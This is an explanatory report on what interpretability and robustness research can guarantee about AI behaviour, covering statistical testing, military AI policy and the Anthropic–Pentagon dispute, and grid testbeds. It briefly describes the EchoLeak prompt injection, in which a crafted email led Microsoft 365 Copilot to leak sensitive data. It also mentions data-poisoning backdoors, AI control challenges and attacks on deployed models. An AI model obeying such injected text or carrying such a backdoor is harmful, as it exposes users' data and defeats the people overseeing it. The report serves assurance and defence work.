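# How far interpretability and robustness techniques can make AI behaviour predictable in defence, energy and healthcare

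## What predictable behaviour means and what counts as a guarantee

Interpretability researchers study what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has computed and why it behaves as it does. They might ask whether a model that reads chest X-rays responds to the lungs or to a marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images. A system is robust if it keeps performing as intended when its inputs change, whether by accident or by attack. For example, a robust forecast of electricity demand stays usable when some of the meters supplying its data stop reporting. Governments, regulators and AI developers want progress in both areas before lives depend on AI in defence, energy and healthcare, because they hope it will make these systems predictable. It therefore matters what "predictable" means and what would count as a guarantee.

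What can be predicted or guaranteed depends largely on the type of model. A narrow model does one task, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram or forecasting tomorrow's load on a power grid. Its inputs have a fixed format, and a tester can usually say what the right answer would have been. A general-purpose model is a large model, usually a language model, used for many tasks. It can often act through tools, for instance to search a hospital's records and send a referral. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out predictability as a research area, points out that such a model has no single task and therefore no specification to verify it against. An AI agent (a model that plans and acts over many steps) produces a chain of plans, tool calls and stored notes. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a minor error early in this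 chain can cascade into a high-impact action.

### Accuracy, consistency and explanation

A system behaves predictably when people can state the limits of its behaviour before deployment and the system then stays within them. For example, a hospital using a model to read mammograms needs to know in advance which kinds of image the model misreads, and how often, but it doesn't need to foresee every reading. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety.

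Accuracy differs from predictability because it is an average. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define accuracy as the expected loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) over the data distribution that the developers observed. They define robustness as a limit on the loss across a family of distributions. An average over one distribution does not show where the errors fall. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. The first system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a simple curve in one variable forecasts it quite well. The second depends on fog in the same way, and two more depend on both. Forecasting the remaining two would take far more complicated functions, if there is any pattern to find. Although all six are equally accurate, passengers using the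 first system could plan a trip sensibly by choosing a straighter road, while those using the last two would be guessing.

Consistency means that the same input gives the same output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured it by having AI agents attempt every task five times. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task. Four successes out of five score 0.36. Five successes score 1, but so do five failures, so an agent can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They switched off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Consistency of outcomes was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat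 larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most coped well when the researchers made tools fail.

Inconsistency on that scale makes an agent hard to predict, but removing it would not be enough to make the agent predictable. A typical narrow model is already deterministic, so it gives the same mammogram the same score every time. A radiologist still cannot predict from this how the model will score the next patient's mammogram, which it has never processed.

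Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability in military AI. A system should do what people expect of it, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. It can meet one of these requirements without the other. An operator who has logged a model's errors for years may forecast them well without knowing their cause, and an investigator may fully explain one accident but be unable to foresee the next. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, similarly distinguishes between projects that may need to explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, and projects where an accident may be impermissible, which want a transparent model so that people can predict what it will do.

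### Which errors an operator can plan around

Suppose a breast-screening programme has to choose between two AI systems for reading mammograms. System A misreads 1% of mammograms, and all its errors are known to occur on images from one older make of scanner. System B misreads 0.1%, and nobody can foresee which ones. Over 100,000 mammograms, A makes 1,000 errors and B makes 100, so B is clearly more accurate.

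If the older scanners produce 2% of the images, the programme can send those 2,000 images to radiologists and use A for the other 98,000, where A makes no errors. To catch B's 100 errors, radiologists would have to reread all 100,000 images, which leaves little reason to use B. A is therefore the better system to plan around, even though it makes ten times as many errors. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues likewise prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

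*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) provides some experimental support for this. It reports on work in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one user study, participants worked with AIs that commanded simulated troops, and the researchers had planted failures in these AIs. One AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood their AI better made better choices about when to switch it on and could work around its failures, for example by luring enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that a human-AI team may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable but complex one.

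Real failures, though, seldom follow rules as crisp as those used to plant failures in experiments. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, note that when a model works on images or other high-dimensional data, the boundary between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong is far from obvious. In a military coalition, an analyst may also be using a partner's software for the first time. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users learn over many interactions when to trust a system, and argues that updates should stay compatible with what they have learned. An update that makes fewer errors, but makes them in new places, could leave the team worse off, at least for a while.

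The preference for A also depends on staff or software being able to recognise the known kind of case before the output takes effect, and on someone having the capacity to handle the diverted cases. The programme might well choose B if the older scanners produced 60% of the images, and it might also do so if errors were easy to undo. A known weakness is a liability in war because an enemy who learns of it can trigger it on purpose.

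### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, the conditions under which it holds, and the level of certainty that it holds. For example, a guarantee for a model that reads mammograms might be that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 cancers larger than a centimetre (property), on images from two named types of scanner, taken of women aged 50 to 69 in one region (conditions), with 95% confidence (certainty). "The model is 99.9% accurate" is not a guarantee, because it includes only part of a property and no conditions or level of certainty.

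Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, arrive at almost the same three parts from engineering practice. They hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" of intended users, inputs and tools, and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes unauthorised actions and privacy breaches on the way to a correct result, which matters far more for agents than for a model that returns a single score. They also hold that when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old results may no longer apply, and testers have to repeat the affected tests. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model from a provider may not control when the model changes.

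Certainty comes from four kinds of assurance, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of assurance | What it establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The property holds for every case in a defined set | The set and the mathematical description match the real system |
| Statistical bound | The failure rate lies below a stated figure, with stated confidence | The trials are independent and resemble use |
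| Test record | The system passed or failed in these particular cases | Somebody's view that the cases are a good guide to others |
| Expert judgement | Informed people believe that the property holds | Their experience with similar systems |

The ranking is by certainty within the stated conditions, and a higher-ranked guarantee can be less useful. A certificate, which is a proof that tiny changes to an image never alter a model's answer, covers much less of a hospital's work than a statistical bound from a year of screening. Software engineers have long argued over the top two rows. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) contrasts estimates of the failure rate from realistic testing with "evidence of perfection" from proofs, reviews and inspections.

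Some expert judgement is always needed, because even when there is a proof, someone has to judge whether it proves the right thing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. Much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so they expect expert judgement to remain important. In practice, engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a structured argument called a safety case.

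### The rule of three

How much certainty does a run of successes buy? Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can work out how large p could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the p that solves

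(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without complications cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%. For an AI system, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and a claim of 1 in a million needs about 3 million such trials. The trials make rates above the bound implausible, but the true rate may be far below it.

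Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs 4,600 clean trials instead of 3,000. One failure has about the same effect, raising the 95% bound to roughly 4.7/n. A stricter target can add many more trials because the number needed grows in proportion, so a tenfold stricter target needs ten times as many.

Even 3,000 trials can be hard to collect, depending on what counts as a trial. For missed cancers, each trial is a woman who has cancer. If 6 in every 1,000 screened women have it, 3,000 trials take half a million screenings. A day-ahead forecast of electricity demand gives one trial a day, so 3,000 trials take more than eight years. The grid will have changed by then, and days in the same heatwave are not independent trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this kind of test to models that answer yes or no,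 and allows for developers who have already tuned a model to pass. The guarantee must also limit false alarms, because a cancer detector that flags every image never misses a cancer.

Testing of this kind is impractical for the most demanding targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. The paper allows an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 16 months of testing.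 But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, and that often takes much longer than producing it.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Heavy use of general-purpose models creates the same problem for ordinary software. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that, with perhaps more than a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion runs without a failure to support that rate.

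### When the trials do not resemble use

The derivation used the same p for the trials and for the real world. That is no longer justified under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was built and tested on. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies enemy vehicles and is then used on vehicles with a camouflage pattern missing from its training data. They write that nobody can guarantee the performance of an AI service on such data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the same worry about AI weapons that misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

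The bound can be far too low when vehicles in the field differ from those in the trials. Suppose 3,000 clean trials all used vehicles in the old camouflage, and a tenth of the vehicles in the field now have a new pattern. The trials still limit the failure rate on old-pattern vehicles to 1 in 1,000, but they put no limit on the new pattern, where the model might fail every time. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. That is a hundred times the original bound, and nothing in the test record would reveal it. Even 3 million clean trials on the old pattern would leave the ceiling at about 10%. Adding just 300 clean trials on the new pattern would lower it to about 0.2%, at a somewhat lower confidence because two bounds now have to hold at once. But testers can plan those trials only if they know the new pattern exists.

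For agents, the conditions of a guarantee include what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Testers start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and see whether it gets past that milestone. An agent might fail all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures also depend on the assumption that success rates in deployment, whatever has happened before, are no higher than those measured from the prepared states. The researchers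 call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it.

### Errors that an attacker can look for

Software does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli point out, a program is either correct or incorrect on a given input, and its failures look random only because the outside world supplies inputs randomly. The p in the rule of three is therefore the chance that ordinary use produces an input on which the program fails, so it depends on both the program and its surroundings.

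Under adversarial pressure, someone who can adapt to a system's defences deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Consider an intruder in a power company's network who alters meter readings to spoil the demand forecast. Suppose one combination of readings in a billion makes the forecast fail badly. The company may never see that combination in ordinary operation, and 3 million trials would very probably miss it. An intruder who finds it can submit it every day, which raises the failure rate to 100%. If failures are more common, the intruder needs little skill. By the rule of three, 3,000 random tries against a system that fails once in 1,000 give a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

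Random errors and failures caused by an attacker call for different evidence. A tester needs a large sample that resembles real use to assess random error. Showing that a system resists attack requires either a proof that no change the attacker could make will cause a failure, or a record of capable people who knew the defences, tried hard to beat them and failed. Such a record is weaker evidence than a statistical bound, because the people who tried are not a random sample of future attackers, and the next attacker may have better tools. Pan and colleagues therefore keep the two kinds of testing separate, using rewordings and timeouts to probe ordinary variation and other tests for deliberate attempts to defeat controls. Rabanser and colleagues don't measure attacks, so a good score on their scale is not evidence that a system can resist them.

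General-purpose models are especially exposed because text they read as data can act as an instruction. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without any action by the user. If a company's assistant had handled a million ordinary emails without a leak, the company could have used the rule of three to claim a leak rate below 3 in a million, but that figure would not have applied to hostile emails.

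## What is asked of AI before military use

Armed forces use AI in fast-changing conditions, against opponents who look for its weaknesses, and sometimes to kill. Governments, research agencies and at least one AI developer therefore describe better interpretability or robustness as a prerequisite for military use, but they mean at least four quite different things by it.

A legal requirement is a statute that bars a system from use until it meets a standard. A procurement or certification condition is a standard that a defence ministry writes into its contracts or approval process, and can later rewrite or waive. A research priority is work that a government pays for because it expects the results to make AI safer or more useful, while AI stays in use. A supplier's refusal is a company's decision not to provide its product for some purpose until the product is good enough. These differences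 matter most when nobody can meet the standard, because a statute would then keep the system out of service and a research priority would not.

### Research that the US government wants

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's copy), which the Trump administration published in July 2025, argues that experts know broadly how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. People may therefore struggle to predict what a given system will do, which can make advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan proposes research to address this, including a programme led by DARPA and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

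The plan's argument is weakest where it moves from "unexplained" to "unpredictable", because people can sometimes forecast a system's errors without being able to explain them, as Holland Michel's distinction implies. The step is more convincing for the general-purpose models the plan discusses here, because no record of past errors covers every task people might give them. The plan presents breakthroughs in interpretability and robustness as a way to use AI to its "fullest potential" in national security, and elsewhere it calls for the Pentagon to keep comparing its adoption of AI with that of its rivals. The passage therefore sets a research priority without requiring commanders to wait before using a poorly understood model.

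DARPA runs the programme that followed, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems. DARPA's guide, *AI Forge*, came out in June and invites university teams to propose fast-paced projects on these problems. It lists five challenges each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months. The programme's premise is that private industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

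The most basic of the interpretability challenges is to find causes. Many current methods show only that some feature mattered to an output. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress, which would require scaling up causal methods that so far exist mainly as academic demonstrations. Two other challenges concern long chains of behaviour. The first is to trace failures that may appear hundreds of steps after the event that caused them. Existing behavioural tests are too short for this, and the task is especially hard for an investigator who cannot look inside the model. The second, for investigators who can look inside, is to explain why an agent formed a plan, called a tool or changed its stored notes, which is a much larger question than why it produced one word.

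DARPA also concedes that interpretability methods "do not currently scale", because experts have to tailor the analysis to each model. Automating the work could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead operators to trust a system too much, so DARPA wants any automated explanation to come with continuous checking. The last interpretability challenge, which is less directly military, is how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research beyond human expertise, when there may be no known right answer and some of the judges are AI systems.

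The robustness challenges start with training data. DARPA thinks guaranteeing the integrity of data gathered from across the internet is probably intractable, and a handful of planted files can be enough to create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances). It therefore asks for ways to limit the influence of undetected bad data. For deployed systems, it judges static defences insufficient against an adversary who probes repeatedly, perhaps using another AI to make thousands of attempts a second. It aims instead to make attacks require more effort and resources, which is sensible but far short of a guarantee. DARPA has a much bolder aim for groups of cooperating agents. It wants designs that no adversary can manipulate into catastrophic failure, even after taking over some of the agents.

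Models that keep learning from new data in the field pose another challenge. An enemy can feed such a model misleading data, and researchers need ways to tell this apart from an innocent change in conditions. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, so researchers must solve the security problems. This is nearly the opposite of a prerequisite, because it justifies use first and expects assurance to follow. Continual learning also undermines testing. If old results may no longer apply once someone changes a model, as Pan and colleagues hold, then the test results for a model that changes itself every day will soon be out of date.

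DARPA's remaining robustness challenge, which may matter most for binding rules, is to replace ad hoc evaluations with common measures credible enough to support certification and deployment decisions. Until such measures exist, officials who must certify that a system is "robust" have no agreed way to check.

Progress so far has been mostly organisational. By late October 2026 DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to a request for information, which it took as proof of nationwide demand. It was still using the future tense to describe the forum that will choose and fund the projects and the nonprofit that will run the forum. The responses show that universities are interested, but not that any of the guide's 15 problems is closer to a solution.

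### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set its own condition. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, the company's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but mainly because of its threat to civil liberties.

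Amodei's claim, which he used to argue against deployment, is expert judgement, the weakest of the four kinds of assurance. It deserves some weight, since a developer sees many of its models' failures and Anthropic was putting government business at risk. But he gave no failure rate and named no test that would change his mind, so the Pentagon couldn't have known when a model was good enough. He was also describing the models of February 2026. His second reason was that, without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. A more robust model would not supply those guardrails by itself. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but the Pentagon did not accept.

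The Pentagon wanted no such exceptions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180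 days.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Forces that plan around a tool need to know it will be available, and in a democracy the government normally decides how to fight within the law. Amodei himself accepted that the department makes military decisions. But forces can plan around a limit written into a contract, unlike a supplier's sudden decision to switch a system off during an operation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology in that ad hoc way.

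"Any lawful use" is a procurement condition that binds the supplier but sets no standard for the model, so a company could accept it and still deliver a system that fails unpredictably.

The dispute then went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under a 2018 law on procurement security. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s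 Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A court win for Anthropic would not settle whether its models are reliable enough to control weapons. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company argues that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. A supplier's refusal also restrains the Pentagon only if it has no alternative, and it has already largely moved away from Anthropic. Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI workload had left the company.

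### The rules on military AI

With Anthropic's condition removed, the main American rules on autonomous weapons are ones that the Pentagon writes for itself. It issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense said that all weapons need extensive testing, and that senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless an exemption applies.

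The 2023 directive also contains requirements that bear directly on predictability. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) lists among its aims that weapons function as expected and intended, that their use has geographical limits, and that people can terminate them. A geographical limit narrows the conditions that testers have to cover, but the weather, the targets and the enemy's tactics can still change within the same area.

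The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase still has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports disagreement even about what "autonomous weapons" means. Outsiders can't easily learn from how the directive is applied either, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

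The directive is a certification condition, and the department can change it without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. Gallego wrote that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgement.

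The order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets a general condition for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. They must assure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term:

| Term | Definition in the memorandum | What a tester would still need to know |
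|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Which conditions, and how many clean trials are enough |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | What level, and how far outside |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives | How to confirm that the shaping worked |
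| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system and take corrective action | How quickly someone must notice and act |

These are sensible qualities to ask for, but they are not yet guarantees without the details in the last column. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification, which could supply some of those details. It also makes research on all four qualities a priority, subject to funding.

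The memorandum does not include interpretability among the qualities that agencies must secure before they adopt a system. Steerability comes closest, since it concerns a system's internal behaviour, but developers can shape a model through training without understanding what has changed inside it. Less than a year earlier, the Action Plan had treated poor understanding of AI systems as a central obstacle to using them where lives are at stake.

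The memorandum is firmer about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification would help predictability, because testers would know when to repeat their tests. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see the clause on ending contracts as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

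Congress could make some of these conditions legally binding. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This wording covers ordinary changes in conditions and deliberate attack, so testers would need separate evidence for each. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses and bar the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

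One provision comes close to requiring interpretability, because systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets. This is easy for a simple rule-based weapon. A neural network can log its inputs and scores, but DARPA is still paying researchers to work on whether anyone can recover its "logic". Congress would then have to decide whether a log is enough, or whether a weapon must stay out of service if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association described the legislation's path through Congress as uncertain.

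In Britain, the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and to perform as expected within acceptable limits that the ministry keeps under review. Unlike the American memorandum, the British principles also require the relevant people to appropriately understand a system and its outputs. A 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, sets out how project teams should put the principles into practice. Like the American requirements, the principles are conditions for certification, and the ministry decides what counts as "acceptable" or "appropriately" understood. The European Union has a binding AI Act, but Constantin points out that it excludes defence entirely.

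### Use before the research is finished

Armed forces have used AI without waiting for better interpretability. When Amodei published his statement, the US military and other national security agencies were already using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. News organisations later reported that US forces had used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, through Maven, a military system for analysing data and identifying targets. The government's plan had described the inner workings of such models as poorly understood months earlier.

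This does not show that anyone broke a rule. If a person approved each target, Amodei's refusal did not cover the use, because it applied only to weapons with no human in the loop. The use also did not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the senior review did not apply. A general-purpose model can therefore influence who is killed without meeting the conditions that both the Pentagon and Anthropic attach to full autonomy.

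How much this matters depends on whether the person approving the targets can catch the model's errors, which requires knowing where it goes wrong and having time to check. Someone who is approving a long list of targets and doesn't know which kinds the model tends to misidentify would have to recheck them all, like the radiologists using System B in the mammogram example. According to DARPA's guide, military AI is expected to act at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight, so it is hard to see how anyone could do that much rechecking.

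The Pentagon also has few people to enforce such conditions. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. That office had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions as of February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Understaffing alone doesn't prove that reviews were poor, since other offices also test weapons. But the operational testing office, which would get the hardest new duties under the Senate bill, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in the same year.

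The Pentagon is meanwhile planning a new command that would add to what needs oversight. Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and on 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. No comparable deadline requires AI Forge's research to succeed before the new command can use autonomous weapons.

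## What is asked of AI before use in power grids and clinics

The Pentagon writes most of its own rules on AI, but power companies and makers of medical devices answer to outside regulators, who can fine a company or keep a product off the market. These regulators had strict safety rules long before machine learning, and most of what they have written about AI is advice on how to meet those rules. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. It makes robustness and transparency legal requirements, but these do not yet apply in either sector.

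### Explanations for people in control rooms

A grid operator has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, and a mistake can black out a whole region. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support, meaning that the software provides forecasts and recommendations to people in the control room, who make the decisions.

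The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada, takes a similar view in its white paper on AI in real-time operations. NERC wants AI tools to come with explanations, companies to validate the tools before relying on them, and human operators to keep the authority to overrule them.

These requests depend on one another. Suppose a model recommends starting an expensive gas plant because it expects a surge in demand at six o'clock. An operator who can see that the forecast relies on a single weather station, and knows that the station is faulty, has a good reason to overrule the model. Without an explanation, she still has the authority to overrule it, but little except its past record to help her decide. That record has the least data on the conditions that matter most, because ten years may include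 one severe winter storm or none.

The white paper is not binding, unlike NERC's reliability standards, which power companies must follow. These standards mostly concern how a company runs its grid, whatever software it uses. For example, a company that operates transmission lines must ensure that someone assesses the state of its system at least every 30 minutes. If it missed an assessment because an AI tool failed, it would still be breaking the rule. This gives companies a reason to be careful with AI, but the rule doesn't specify how robust or interpretable a tool has to be.

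Nuclear regulators have more power to reject an AI system before it is used. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises developers to start from established safety engineering and to take more care as the AI becomes more autonomous and its failures more serious. This is also only guidance, but nobody may run a nuclear plant without a licence, and the operator has to satisfy the regulator that the plant is safe. A regulator can therefore reject an AI system for lack of evidence that it is safe, even without a rule about AI.

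### Test platforms for the grid

The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two platforms on which power companies and their suppliers can test AI. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (Department of Energy, 2026) introduced the first, Mjölnir, in April. Users upload a model that supports grid operations or planning and subject it to a range of attacks. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an intruder has compromised it. A company choosing between two demand forecasters can see which one resists these attacks better and by how much.

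Testing forecasters against a platform's list of attacks helps a buyer compare them, but it doesn't limit what a new attack could do. If one forecaster withstands 95% of the attacks and another 80%, the first is probably the better purchase. Still, a real intruder needs only one attack that works, and can use one that isn't on the list.

The second platform, Stormbreaker, followed in July and evaluates language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's performance depends on the underlying model, its instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on skills, the available tools and the environment. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, but Stormbreaker lets users change the other components too, in two kinds of test.

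In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more components and hold everything else fixed. For example, they might give an agent that diagnoses faults at a substation a different set of tools and check whether it still finds the faults. They would need to run each version many times, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often get different results on the same task. If each of the six components has five options, changing one at a time from a standard set-up takes 25 versions, while testing every combination takes 15,625. Testing only the 25 would miss a failure that occurs only when two changes are combined, such as a new prompt and a new tool.

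In "limit discovery", testers keep making a scenario harder until the model fails. The substation agent might cope with two, four and eight simultaneous false alarms but fail at 16. Of the techniques available to the energy sector, this comes closest to making behaviour predictable, because it gives a company a limit to state before deployment. However, it works only if the model handles easier scenarios reliably and fails on harder ones. An agent that fails unpredictably might handle eight false alarms one day and fail on three the next, and the measured limit would then make it seem safer than it is.

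At Idaho National Laboratory, researchers can try AI on a real grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, where a bad recommendation affects actual lines and relays. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's Testing for AI Grid Resilience initiative, which covers invented but believable outputs, plausible bad advice and attacks that manipulate data. At its first workshop, suppliers were keen to sell AI tools, but many admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. Researchers and companies then started a project called AMARANTH, with Department of Energy funding, to work on AI safety and resilience. As of August 2025, the initiative's working groups had not yet developed the testing procedures.

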